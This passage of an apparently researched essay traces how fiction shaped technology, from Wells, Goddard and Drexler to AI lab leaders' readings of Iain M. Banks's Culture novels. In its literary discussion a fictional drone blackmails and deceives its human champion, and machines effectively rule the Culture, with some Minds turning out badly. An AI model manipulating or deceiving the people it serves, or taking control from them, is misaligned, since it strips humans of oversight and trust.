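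Wells therefore gave Szilard an idea of what success would look like, and Szilard's most distinctive response was to try to keep the physics secret. There is little reason to think the bomb would have arrived much later without the novel. Funding also depended far more on the war than on anyone's imagination. The US Navy told Szilard in 1939 that it had almost no way to support his work, and Columbia's government contract in November 1940 was for $40,000. After the United States entered the war, the Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion.

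### Atoms for Peace and "too cheap to meter"

Wells had also imagined atomic energy running the world's industry, and after 1945 governments made similar promises. President Eisenhower made the best-known of them to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Most of the first half of his *Atoms for Peace* address (Eisenhower Library, 1953) is about weapons. He said that the United States had exploded 42 test devices, that its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and that the Soviet Union had atomic bombs too. He then proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and supplying electricity to "the power-starved areas of the world".

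Eisenhower liked the plan partly because it could start without the full system of inspections that had stalled earlier disarmament talks. He also overstated how far the technology had come, saying that peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future" and already existed. An experimental American reactor had powered a few light bulbs in 1951, but the country's first full-scale civilian power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, did not open until 1957.

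The Eisenhower Library traces the speech to the arms race, especially the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in November 1952, days before Eisenhower's election. It also credits the speech with many civilian programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and many countries received reactors, fuel and training. (Amodei has since cited Atoms for Peace as a model for sharing the benefits of AI.) The benefits proved difficult to separate from the dangers. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States.

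Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised more than President Eisenhower had. In September 1954 he told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity at home "too cheap to meter". He also expected them to know famine only from history books, to travel safely at great speed and to live much longer than their parents. Defenders of the nuclear industry have argued since at least 1980 that he meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which his agency was then studying in secret. The historian Thomas Wellock, who wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, searched Strauss's papers and found no evidence for this. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He repeated the phrase and said he hoped to live to see the day. When he revealed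 the fusion programme in 1955, he stressed that it was a very long-range prospect.

The electricity companies disliked the slogan. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it a myth, because fuel makes up only a small part of a household's bill. Even if uranium were free, customers would still have to pay for power stations, wires and repairs. The trade magazine *Electrical World* warned that the slogan would make bills harder to explain. But William Laurence of *The New York Times* gave it prominent coverage and predicted very cheap nuclear fuel within a decade. Strauss had told his audience that he was speaking only for himself, though few people remember this. In 2003 the chairman of the industry's lobby group was still complaining that the phrase had plagued the industry.

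The N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power* reported that in June 1956 Strauss criticised proposals in Congress for a big government-financed programme of atomic power stations and said that America was not in a "kilowatt race" with the Soviet Union. He did not use the forecast about household bills to demand a faster programme. Members of Congress who wanted such a race could appeal to Soviet competition without that forecast.

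Nuclear power became a large industry, and reactors now supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, though that electricity is still metered. Jasanoff and Kim compared the United States and South Korea and showed that governments attached very different national hopes to the same technology. No evidence connects Strauss's sentence to *The World Set Free*, and scientists had been promising limitless atomic energy since Soddy's day. The tradition that Wells made popular probably gave officials in the 1950s a familiar way to talk about abundance. The weapons programme and the navy contributed more to the reactors themselves than this tradition did. The weapons programme had already paid for the uranium plants and trained the engineers, and the navy's submarine reactor led to the one at Shippingport.

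### The rocket pioneers and their novels

Spaceflight offers stronger evidence that fiction can set a person's goal. Early in 1898 the *Boston Post* serialised a version of Wells's *The War of the Worlds* that moved the Martian invasion to New England. Robert Goddard, a fifteen-year-old in Worcester, Massachusetts, read it and then its sequel, *Edison's Conquest of Mars*. American Heritage's *God Pity A One-Dream Man* (2025) quotes him as saying that Wells's story "gripped my imagination tremendously". On 19 October 1899 he climbed a cherry tree to prune it and imagined a machine rising towards Mars. He marked that date in his diary for the rest of his life, and he reread *The War of the Worlds* every Christmas. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor* also traces his vow to reach space to the two serials. NAWE's *Will your children inherit your e-books*, which describes Goddard's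 own copy of the novel, reports that at fifty he wrote to thank Wells and received a friendly reply.

The diary makes this better evidence than most recollections of a favourite childhood story. Goddard read the story before he formed the goal, the goal (Mars) came from the story, and his devotion to it was private and lasted for decades. He had little to gain from inventing the connection, since newspapers already mocked his interest in the Moon and a link to fantasy could only invite more mockery.

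The novels were no help with the engineering. Wells's Martians and Jules Verne's travellers to the Moon are both fired from cannons, and the shock would have killed any living passenger. Goddard's first idea, a weight whirling around a shaft, could not work either. After trying wooden models, he decided that Newton's laws might be right after all and changed schools to study physics. In March 1906 he concluded that space travel was physically impossible. Three years later he noticed that his calculations had assumed the low efficiency of ordinary gunpowder rockets, which turned about 5% of their fuel's energy into motion. He calculated that at 50% efficiency, 243 pounds of nitroglycerin could send one pound free of the Earth. He then turned to liquid fuels, and in March 1926 he launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose 41 feet.

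Hermann Oberth, whose 1923 book convinced many German engineers that spaceflight was possible, acknowledged a large debt to Verne, and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia had read him too. In New York, the staff of the magazine *Science Wonder Stories* founded the American Interplanetary Society in 1930. A few years earlier, the Belgian science-fiction writer J.-H. Rosny had coined the word "astronautics" at a dinner in Paris. But the engineers who soon took over the rocket societies often had more practical motives. Some had lost their jobs in the Depression and wanted to keep up their skills, though several remembered simply that rocketry was fun.

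Goddard's career also shows how much rocketry depended on money. Between 1917 and 1941 he received $209,940 in grants, mostly from the Guggenheim family's foundation. According to American Heritage, this was more than any other American scientist received for a single project before the Second World War. He worked almost alone, published little, and never sent a rocket above 9,000 feet. Wernher von Braun, who like Goddard had dreamed of the planets since boyhood, joined the German Rocket Society as a young man. He then went to work for the German army, which wanted rockets to bombard cities. His team's V-2 missile climbed nearly sixty miles on 3 October 1942.

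### Von Braun sells space to the public

After the war von Braun moved to the United States and found the public doubtful about spaceflight. In a 1949 Gallup poll, only 15% of Americans said rockets would carry people to the Moon within fifty years. In *Space and the American Imagination*, a book outline written for NASA, the political scientist Howard McCurdy (1994) examines how that changed. He argues that the science fiction of the 1930s and 1940s had inspired many future space leaders but laid only a "weak foundation" among everybody else. Readers enjoyed the adventures but didn't believe in the rockets. In his view, a deliberate campaign by scientists, writers, artists and industrialists persuaded the public.

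The campaign began with a symposium at a New York planetarium in October 1951, organised by Willy Ley, a rocket writer who had left Germany in the 1930s. The symposium inspired a series in *Collier's*, a weekly magazine with a circulation of three to four million according to the Disney fan site MousePlanet. The first instalment, *Man will conquer space soon*, appeared on 22 March 1952 and proposed a space station within ten years at "twice the cost of the atom bomb". Chesley Bonestell's paintings of the spacecraft looked like photographs. In *Crossing the Last Frontier*, his contribution to the series, von Braun (1952) also pointed out the military advantages for whichever country got there first.

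Ward Kimball, a Disney producer, read the series and asked von Braun to advise on television programmes for the studio's new theme park. Von Braun "pounced on the opportunity", according to the NASA historian Mike Wright's *Article on Von Braun and Walt Disney*. The resulting film, *Man in Space*, aired on ABC on 9 March 1955. The campaigners had moved from telling stories about imaginary heroes to showing the public machines with dimensions, budgets and a timetable.

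McCurdy reports that belief in a Moon rocket rose from 15% in 1949 to 41% in 1957. But according to the television station KEYT, the two polls asked different questions. The 1949 poll asked about the next fifty years, while in 1957 Gallup asked people to guess a date, and about 40% chose one within the next quarter-century or so. Since the later answers concern a shorter period, the real shift may have been larger than McCurdy's figures suggest. A poll about five years after the first had already found 38%, so most of the change seems to have come before Disney's first broadcast. *Collier's* is a more plausible cause, though its readers were also seeing news of guided missiles and hydrogen bombs.

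People can believe that something will happen without wanting to pay for it or take part. In a 1955 poll, only 9% of Americans said they would join the first flight to the Moon. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, collected surveys from the following decade and found that the Apollo programme's popularity is mostly a myth. Throughout the 1960s, between 45% and 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. In the summer of 1965, a third wanted to cut the space budget and only 16% wanted to increase it. Only one poll, taken in July 1969 at the time of the Moon landing, found that a majority (53%) thought Apollo was worth its cost.

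Cold War rivalry explains the funding much better. In December 1959, 44% of Americans expected the Soviet Union to put the first person on the Moon and 35% expected the United States to, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. President Eisenhower had preferred a modest programme of satellites and research. McCurdy himself accepts that the spirit of adventure could not win approval for more than that, and that space enthusiasts got their funding by tying their plans to fear of the Soviet Union. In 1961, a few weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in orbit, President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing by the end of the decade.

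When the space race conflicted with the popular vision of spaceflight, NASA put the race first. Ley had told readers that nobody could go to the Moon until engineers had built a space station, and NASA's early plans followed roughly the order that *Collier's* had made familiar. Kennedy's deadline left no time for a station, so Apollo went without one.

McCurdy's bibliography cites Granger causality to justify treating culture as a cause. One variable Granger-causes another if knowing its past values improves a prediction of the second. Magazine campaigns might well pass this test because they came before the budgets, but they could pass it without having caused them. Fear of Soviet rockets could have both sold magazines in 1952 and persuaded Congress in 1961. Launius's later work also weakens the case for culture as a cause. *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal* (Cowing, 2018)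 reproduces an abstract in which Launius concludes that public support mattered less to the agency than most writers have assumed.

The campaign probably did more to shape what the public expected after Apollo. Von Braun and his colleagues had promised large wheel-shaped stations and spacecraft as routine as airliners. Space shuttle planners talked of up to sixty flights a year, but the shuttle made only nine in 1985, its busiest year. McCurdy blames much of the public's disappointment with NASA on this gap. Arthur C. Clarke, whose books had helped build the expectations, later said that early enthusiasts would have given up if they had known that the first tickets to the Moon would cost $10 billion per passenger. Von Braun was already looking for new help in 1965, when he invited Walt Disney to his rocket centre in Alabama. The Walt Disney Family Museum's *Walt Disney and Space Exploration*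 quotes NASA's Mike Wright as saying that von Braun hoped the visit would "rekindle Disney's enthusiasm".

### Drexler's assemblers and the nanotechnology budget

In *The Visioneers* (2013), the historian W. Patrick McCray coined the word "visioneers" for people who imagine a sweeping technological future, do some of the engineering themselves and promote the idea to the public and politicians. One of his two main subjects is K. Eric Drexler, who worked on designs for space colonies as a student at MIT. Drexler published a paper on building things molecule by molecule in 1981 and a popular book on the idea, *Engines of Creation*, in 1986.

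Drexler's *Engines of Creation* is nonfiction, but its central machine, the assembler, did not exist. An assembler would be far smaller than a cell and would push reactive molecules into chosen positions to build almost any stable structure. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, which would make goods extremely cheap. Drexler described medical machines that could repair cells, and warned that badly designed replicators might consume the living world, a disaster he named "grey goo". Science fiction soon borrowed the idea. Microscopic "nanites" appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1989, and Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* (1995) is set in a society built on such machines.

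Drexler reached people with the power to act. In 1992 he testified to a Senate subcommittee at the invitation of Al Gore, who became vice-president the next year. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 and lobbied hard for federal money, wrote in 2003 that *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology. But the discovery that won Smalley the prize, a football-shaped molecule of sixty carbon atoms, dates from 1985, before the book appeared. IBM researchers in Zurich had invented the scanning tunnelling microscope in 1981, and their colleagues in California used one in 1989 to spell out the company's initials in 35 xenon atoms. These advances would have made nanoscale research attractive even without Drexler's book.

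In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies. He spoke of shrinking the contents of the Library of Congress into a device the size of a sugar cube and of finding tumours when they were only a few cells across. He warned that some of these goals would take twenty years or more. A 1999 government brochure was titled *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*. Readers of Drexler would have recognised the phrase, but the agencies mostly funded chemistry, materials science and electronics.

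Drexler's vision soon became a nuisance to the people spending the money. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, drew on it in a widely read magazine article that proposed giving up some lines of research. The following year, Smalley raised two objections to the assembler in *Scientific American*. A machine that controlled a chemical reaction atom by atom would need many fingers, which would be too fat to fit into the space because they would themselves be made of atoms. The fingers would also be too sticky, since the atoms they carried would bond to them and would not come off.

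Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He argued that molecular machines could not be impossible in principle, because ribosomes, the structures in living cells that make proteins, already build complex molecules from instructions. In an exchange of open letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips. He ended by saying that Drexler and his followers had "scared our children".

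Smalley's objections were stronger against one kind of assembler than against assemblers in general, but Drexler never showed that his own kind could be built at reasonable cost. Smalley was more successful politically. That same month, President Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An early version of the law called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's term for what assemblers would do, but the final version called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", a more conventional subject. In 2006 a National Research Council committee reviewed the calculations behind Drexler's proposals and concluded that nobody could yet predict reliably what such systems would achieve.

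Federal agencies have since spent more than $40 billion under the initiative. The money has supported better catalysts, sensors, coatings and drug delivery, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Drexler's book supplied a popular word, some early excitement and at least one influential recruit, but very little of the research programme. Its vision was useful to the agencies while they were seeking money but became a liability once they had it. Officials defended the budget with talk of a new industrial revolution and of competition from Japan and Europe, and universities welcomed the funds because spending on physics and chemistry had lagged behind spending on medicine.

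### Remembering the stories that came true

The stories of Szilard at the traffic light and Goddard in the cherry tree are famous because the bomb and the rocket worked. Nobody writes biographies of boys who read the newspaper serial that Goddard read, vowed to build a heat ray and never did. Historians who start from a successful invention and look back for fiction that anticipated it will usually find some, because novelists have imagined so many inventions.

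Studying only successful inventions can make fiction seem more influential than it is. Suppose novelists popularize 100 inventions and ignore another 100, and engineers eventually build ten from each group. An invention then has a 10% chance of being built with or without a story. But anyone who examined only the twenty successes would find a story behind half of them, and might conclude that fiction is a powerful force in technology. To learn whether stories matter, a researcher has to compare the success rates of the two groups, which means counting the failures as well.

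Space colonies, the other main subject of McCray's book, are a well-documented failure. In 1974 Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, proposed huge rotating habitats in space, with farms, rivers and artificial gravity. He thought the first, with about 10,000 inhabitants, could be ready by the late 1980s. Few imagined technologies have had better preparation. Stories about inhabited satellites went back to Edward Everett Hale's *The Brick Moon* in 1869. *Collier's* had shown von Braun's wheel-shaped space station to millions of readers, and Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* had shown a similar one in 1968. O'Neill also had sound physics, NASA-sponsored studies and a society of devoted followers, among them the young Drexler.

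Gerard O'Neill never got the money for his space colonies. After a 1977 television report on them, William Proxmire, the senator who oversaw NASA's budget, promised "not a penny for this nutty fantasy". The Soviet Union was not building space colonies, so Congress had no rival to compete with. The International Space Station, which received its first long-term crew in 2000, usually houses about seven people.

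O'Neill's colonies would have cost far more than he estimated, so their failure doesn't clearly show what happens when a vision lacks a rival. It does show that decades of attractive stories, a credible scientist and public enthusiasm are not always enough to get a project built. McCurdy's account of the large stations and cheap spaceflights that NASA never delivered supports the same conclusion.

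Technologies can also change the world with hardly any fiction about them beforehand. In April 1956 Malcom McLean, a trucking businessman, loaded 58 metal boxes onto a converted tanker in New Jersey and shipped them to Texas. Dockworkers had previously handled cargo piece by piece, which cost nearly six dollars a ton. His company estimated that loading the boxes cost about 16 cents a ton. Shipping containers later transformed world trade and emptied the old docks of New York and London. Novelists had written about Moon rockets for generations but had shown little interest in shipping containers. McLean did not need fiction to persuade shippers, because they could see the savings on their bills.

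A fairer study would choose its stories before knowing how their predictions turned out. A researcher could list every invention in the 1926 issues of *Amazing Stories*, the first science fiction magazine, and match each with a technology of similar difficulty that engineers were then discussing but writers had ignored. The researcher would then trace both lists over the next fifty years, recording who paid for each attempt and whether a war or a foreign rival was involved. Judging which technologies were equally difficult would be hardest, since writers may be drawn to inventions that already look likely, or to ones that look impossible.

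## The Culture novels and what AI lab leaders say they took from them

Historians can check what Robert Goddard later said about *The War of the Worlds* against his diary. By contrast, the AI lab leaders who admire Iain M. Banks have left interviews, social media posts and a passage in one essay, all from after they became well known. Readers can still compare their remarks with the novels and with Banks's own explanation of what he meant.

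Banks published nine Culture novels and several shorter stories between 1987 and 2012. In a 2010 email interview for Jude Roberts's doctoral thesis, he said he had started to imagine the Culture by the 1970s. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes the society's history, economics and politics, and opens by reminding readers that the Culture doesn't really exist. The novelist Ken MacLeod posted the essay to an internet newsgroup on Banks's behalf in August 1994.

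### Life among the Minds

The Culture has about thirty trillion citizens. Most live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that spin to produce gravity, and others live on starships the size of cities. A Mind runs every starship and many of the Orbitals, where it manages the factories, transport and communications. Starships do not need their human passengers, and Banks describes the status of the humans aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

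In the Culture, machines make almost anything a person asks for, and people work only as a hobby. They live for three or four centuries, can switch off pain at will, and can release drugs from their own glands to change their mood. Manners take the place of laws, so someone who behaves badly stops being invited to parties. A small robot follows a murderer for the rest of his life and prevents him from killing again. Every citizen, human or machine, has one vote and may call a ballot on any question.

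Adventures about such contented people are hard to write, so most of the plots concern the Culture's dealings with its neighbours. A section named Contact studies other civilisations and tries to improve them. Its secret service, Special Circumstances, does work the Culture would rather not discuss, including blackmail, sabotage and assassination. In *Use of Weapons*, the agent Diziet Sma tells a recruit that Special Circumstances deals in "the moral equivalent of black holes", where the usual rules of right and wrong break down. He says some people might call this an excuse for bad behaviour, and she concedes that they might be right. In *Iain M Banks' Universe*, Spufford (2013) recalls Banks's more cheerful summary of the Culture as "hippies with enormous guns".

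The interventions can go badly wrong. The Chelgrians in *Look to Windward* evolved from predators and live under a rigid caste system, which Contact secretly tries to undermine by supporting an egalitarian movement. A civil war follows that kills billions, and the Culture has to admit its part in starting it. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), the literary scholar Alan Jacobs observes that the Minds can run an Orbital with thirty billion inhabitants, yet they failed to predict how another species would react. He suspects that their power works mainly on people who speak their language and use their drugs.

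### The plot of *The Player of Games*

Lab leaders mention *The Player of Games* (1988) more often than any other Culture novel. Its hero, Jernau Morat Gurgeh, is the Culture's best game player and has grown bored. Mawhrin-Skel, a drone that Special Circumstances has supposedly rejected, helps him cheat in a match against a gifted girl and records him doing it. The drone then blackmails him into accepting a job that Contact has offered him and asking Contact to take the drone back in return.

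The job takes Gurgeh to the Empire of Azad, a cruel state in which one of three sexes dominates the other two. The empire assigns posts according to the results of a tournament in a board game, also called Azad, and the winner becomes emperor. The game is so complicated that players' strategies tend to express their whole political outlook. Gurgeh learns to play during the two-year voyage, enters the tournament as a curiosity, and keeps winning.

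When Gurgeh is losing an important match, his escort, a drone named Flere-Imsaho, takes him through the slums and shows him the torture that high officials watch for entertainment, and he goes back and wins. By then he has been speaking the empire's language for so long that the change in his personality is obvious to a drone. Jacobs points out that Gurgeh begins to play "as the Culture", spreading authority across the board instead of concentrating it, only after he goes back to speaking Marain, the Culture's language. Minds invented Marain to shape how its speakers think.

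In the final, Gurgeh is close to defeating the emperor, Nicosar, when Nicosar orders his guards to massacre the spectators. A shot meant for Gurgeh bounces off Flere-Imsaho's protective field and kills the emperor, and the empire collapses. Gurgeh learns afterwards that Special Circumstances had intended something like this all along. According to SFcrowsnest's *The Player of Games*, the Culture had sent "exactly the player whose style will say what it wants said". The last page reveals to the reader, but apparently never to Gurgeh, that the narrator is Flere-Imsaho and that it was also Mawhrin-Skel, the drone that blackmailed him into going.

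### Socialist utopia, liberal utopia or comfortable captivity

In his 1994 essay, Banks states his conviction, which he knew was unfashionable, that a planned economy can be both more productive and morally better than a market economy. He argues that markets make no distinction between leaving material unused and leaving conscious beings to suffer, while intelligent planners can look further ahead and choose their aims. He adds that real planned economies always lacked the most important element, ordinary citizens' constant participation in setting the plan's goals. The Culture has become so rich that it no longer needs even a plan.

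Banks sums up the Culture's politics as "socialism within, anarchy without". People who live in space depend on one another and on their machines, so they have to cooperate inside each ship or habitat. Relations between habitats stay loose because habitats can move away from each other.

Jacobs sees the Culture instead as liberalism "writ not just large but as large as possible", a society that gives individuals every freedom they could want. He argues that Banks's stories keep raising doubts about it. In his reading, the Culture resembles George W. Bush's America in forcing its ideals on neighbours who never asked for them, although Banks despised Bush. Scarcity also keeps returning within the Culture. When a famous composer gives a concert in *Look to Windward*, everyone can have a perfect simulation, but people want to attend in person so badly that they start trading favours for seats,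 in effect reinventing money.

The critic Paul Graham Raven has revived this interpretation. In *cultural critique commencing*, he announced on 24 November 2026 that he would reread all of Banks's science fiction with Jacobs's essay as his guide. He had wondered for years how both left-wing fans and "market-fundamentalist titans of the tech world" could hold up the Culture as an example. His answer is that both groups are nearer to the liberal centre than they like to believe. This assumes that they admire the same thing about the Culture. A socialist may love the books for the absence of money and an AI executive for the Minds, without either being closer to the centre than they think. Asking each group which features of the Culture they value most would help settle the question.

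The Culture's harshest critic within the novels is Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, who fights for its religious enemies, the Idirans. He tells a Culture agent, "You're ruled by your machines." Boucher and McAvan take his complaint seriously, arguing that Banks lets his rebels speak and then has them destroy themselves, which leaves life under the Minds as the only decent option.

Banks could have pointed to the vote before the war with the Idirans, when ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight and the minority who refused left to form a peaceful faction. But he concedes that elections are of limited use on a starship. Even the most arrogant ships, he writes, "at least pretend to listen" when their guests ask for a detour to see a supernova. The Minds also usually carry out the results of votes. So the socialist reading is right about how the Culture shares its goods,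 and Horza is right that its citizens could do very little if the Minds stopped being kind.

### Zuckerberg, Bezos, Hassabis and Musk

Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also builds advanced AI, ran a public book club in 2015. Only two of his 23 choices were novels, according to The Economist, and one was *The Player of Games*. The choice shows that he liked the book, or wanted others to read it, but not what he took from it. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called Banks "a huge personal favourite" in connection with Amazon's plan to adapt the novels for television, which he had announced in 2018, so he had a series to promote.

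Hassabis has been more specific. In remarks from 2018 and 2023 that Boucher and McAvan collect, he called the series "brilliant" and "formative" and singled out *Consider Phlebas* and *The Player of Games*. In 2020 he said that the novels show what the universe would be like once humanity "has built AI and co-exists with it". But humanity doesn't build the AIs in these books. Seven or eight other humanoid species founded the Culture, and AIs have designed its AIs for nearly all of its history. When a Contact ship visits Earth in 1977, in the story "The State of the Art", its crew argue about whether to rescue us or destroy us, and the ship decides to leave us alone. Hassabis may mean that any civilisation that built such machines could end up like the Culture. The word "co-exists" is more doubtful, because it doesn't convey how unequal the humans and AIs are.

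For the novels to have formed DeepMind's aims, Hassabis would have to have read Banks well before he co-founded the company in 2010. A letter or notebook from those years would be good evidence that he had, and much stronger evidence than the word "formative" in an interview years later.

Boucher and McAvan's abstract also lists Altman among the declared admirers of Banks, but the evidence they cite for him comes from commentators who associate OpenAI with the Culture, not from anything Altman said.

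Of the AI lab leaders, Musk has talked about Banks the most. In June 2018 he described himself on Twitter as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", as Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025) recounts. That description keeps the anarchy in Banks's formula but drops the socialism. Besides the SpaceX droneships, he has named his family office Excession after one of the novels, and his brain-implant company, Neuralink, has pursued a version of the books' "neural lace". Banks's heirs are wary of such borrowing, and Iain Banks' *FAQs*, on his estate's website, rules out any use of his name or work to promote a product.

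Musk went further in July 2026, in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. He predicted that robots and AI would soon provide more goods and services than anyone could consume, so "money won't matter in 2036". He also predicted that humans would no longer be in charge of the world within ten years. He said people might still work for pleasure, as some grow their own tomatoes. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, he told everyone to read Banks for a picture of this future. When Minton Beddoes replied that Banks was a socialist, Musk insisted that Banks wasn't.

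The tomato example matches the novels, where labour has become a hobby. The denial is false. Banks's essay defends planning against markets at length, and The Guardian's *The big idea* (2025) describes him as an outspoken socialist who could never understand his right-wing fans. Musk's proposal that the US Treasury send people cheques during the transition also has no equivalent in the Culture, which has neither a treasury nor money.

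The historian Niall Ferguson attached great importance to this interview in his August 2026 essay "Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong". He wrote that Musk explicitly acknowledged that his ideas about the impact of AI came straight from Banks. Such an admission would be stronger evidence of Banks's influence than Musk's earlier tributes, because it concerns ideas and not just names. In Gizmodo's version, Musk recommends Banks as a guide to the future. That is weaker evidence, since people often recommend books that agree with what they already think.

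Ferguson's title also treats Banks as a forecaster. Banks did think that AI was probably inevitable if humanity survived, and that conscious machines might arrive within a century of the invention of electronics. But he never predicted the Culture. He suspected that humans might not be rational enough to achieve anything like it, and called our history "arguably, not encouraging".

Musk now predicts that money will disappear and machines will take charge, which are ideas more distinctive of the Culture novels than the wish to build clever machines. But he is doing little to bring about the political part. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* (2026) reports that he holds more than 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX, which now includes his AI business, and that he defends this control as a way to ensure that the company settles Mars. He also said in the interview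 that he wanted a *Star Trek* future, and *Star Trek* has largely done without money too.

Mars is an odd ambition for a follower of Banks. Only a fraction of one per cent of the Culture's people live on planets, and the Culture disapproves of remaking planets for human use, because it can build better homes from loose rubble and leave the wilderness alone. Bezos's hope of housing people in artificial habitats is closer to the books, but although he loves the Culture, he credits the idea to Gerard O'Neill, the Princeton physicist whose space colonies Congress declined to fund. Banks himself admitted that he stole the idea of the Orbital, the Culture's ring-shaped habitat, from Larry Niven's novel *Ringworld*.

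### Amodei and the emperor's defeat

In the introduction to his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says he wants to avoid "sci-fi" baggage. He thinks a science-fictional tone makes people take claims about AI less seriously and "smuggles in a bunch of cultural baggage" about which futures are desirable. He keeps to this rule fairly well, apart from a remark that the economy of the future might run on "Whuffie points", the reputation-based currency in Cory Doctorow's first novel.

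Near the end of his essay, Amodei describes the hero of *The Player of Games* as a member of the Culture, a society "based on principles not unlike those I've laid out here", who travels to a repressive, militaristic empire and defeats its emperor at its own game. To Amodei, the victory shows that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" even in a contest designed by a ruthless society. In a footnote, he writes, "I am breaking my own rule not to make this about science fiction", and explains that few other sources offer such expansive thought experiments about the future.

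His reason for believing that kind values win does not depend on the novel. Most people accept that a child should not die of a preventable disease. It is a short step from there to thinking that every child deserves the same protection, and another to thinking that we should cooperate to provide it. He argues that many small judgements like these add up to democracy, the rule of law and Enlightenment values, because they unite people in a way that destructive impulses do not. He thinks humanity was already heading there, at least "as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get us there sooner.

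Amodei's account fairly summarizes what happens on the board, where Gurgeh's loose, cooperative style does beat Nicosar's. But Amodei leaves out what Special Circumstances did to put Gurgeh there. It chose him because of how he would play, blackmailed him, gave him a drone that manipulated his feelings between matches, and protected him with technology that the empire couldn't match. The Culture could also have conquered Azad but preferred to discredit it. If the story supports any general lesson about values, it is that a kind society can beat a cruel one when it is far more powerful and willing to deceive its own champion.

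The outcome of Gurgeh's match cannot be evidence about history, because Banks decided it, and a socialist who invents a contest between equality and tyranny is likely to let equality win. This is true no matter who arranged the outcome inside the story. Amodei's defenders can rightly say that Special Circumstances got Gurgeh to play but didn't make his moves for him, and that he might have lost. Jacobs notes that the Minds seemed to know from the start that they did not fully understand Azad's politics, so they were taking a gamble.

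The bigger omission is that Amodei's passage praises the Culture's values but never mentions the Minds, the superintelligent machines that run it. Someone who had not read Banks would take it for a liberal democracy in space. Its principles are also less like Amodei's than he suggests. He values the rule of law and wants consistent punishments for those who harm others, whereas the Culture has no laws and relies on social pressure, such as gossip and withheld party invitations. He never proposes in the essay to hand government to machines, and in his chapter on politics he doubts that AI will favour democracy by itself. His example therefore does what his own rule is meant to prevent, because it brings in a picture of the good society in which machines already rule, an arrangement he doesn't endorse.

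The footnote is still better evidence of a real attachment than most of what the other leaders have said. He had just explained why such references do harm, so including this one was slightly inconsistent, and he says he found it hard to leave out. But he could have deleted the paragraph without changing any of his forecasts about medicine or poverty.

### What the admirers leave out

*Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction* (Scientific American, 2026) reports that the historian Jill Lepore asks of stories about robot overlords how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them. Banks answered the equivalent question about the Culture, and his answer is awkward for anyone who runs a company.

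In the 1994 essay, Banks traces the Culture to a rebellion about nine thousand years before the events of the novels. He argues that on a planet, a state or a corporation can surround a breakaway group and starve it, but ships and habitats in space have to be nearly self-sufficient, so they are much harder to control from outside. The authorities can threaten to destroy a rebel habitat, but if they do destroy it, they lose whatever it produced, and the killing creates more rebels. Banks supposes that the authorities won the first such struggles, but the rebels needed to win only once. The ships and habitats that finally escaped from "mature nation-states and autonomous commercial concerns" formed the alliance that became the Culture.

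AI was developing at about the same time, and its help mattered, but in this history no company invents a Mind and then shares the proceeds. The founders were fleeing corporations, among other powers. A lab leader who hopes to reach the Culture by building superintelligence inside a company is proposing a different route, and Banks gives no reason to think it would lead to the same society. He did say that the result would not depend in the long run on the economic system people started from, but his reason was that generations of life in space would change how people treated property and one another. He did not claim that better software would do the same for people who stayed on the ground.

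Nobody owns the machines in the Culture, either, and Minds are citizens with votes. Banks thought it wrong to exploit a conscious machine, so simple computers that feel nothing do the factory work, and the Culture's AIs think of them as glorified calculators. An AI lab that built a Mind in his sense would have to give up the right to own it, sell its services or switch it off. This may be one reason lab leaders' tributes to Banks dwell on what the machines provide. Banks also wrote that a person's access to power in the Culture should be "in inverse proportion to their desire for it". People there who want to be emperors mostly play games in virtual reality, and the most determined like to own a private starship.

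Everything else depends on the kindness of the Minds, which Banks explains only briefly. The Culture's AIs design new AIs within broad limits. Each must want to live, to experience things and to understand them, and must find its own existence rewarding. The limits don't require goodwill towards humans. Banks argues only that such machines would quite possibly agree to help the civilisation that made them, and that programmers might be able to make this more likely, but he allows that they might also refuse to have anything to do with us. Even in the Culture a small number turn out badly, and the others offer them a redesign, a smaller role or exile.

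Banks also argues that superintelligent machines wouldn't take over the universe and fill it with copies of themselves, because they would be bored. A Mind enjoys discovering what it doesn't know, and a universe full of copies would contain nothing new. This argument applies only to machines that already value novelty, since what counts as boring depends on what one wants. Banks could assume in his novels that somebody had solved the alignment problem, but labs can't, and the books don't explain how to solve it.

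### Misreading, looting or justification

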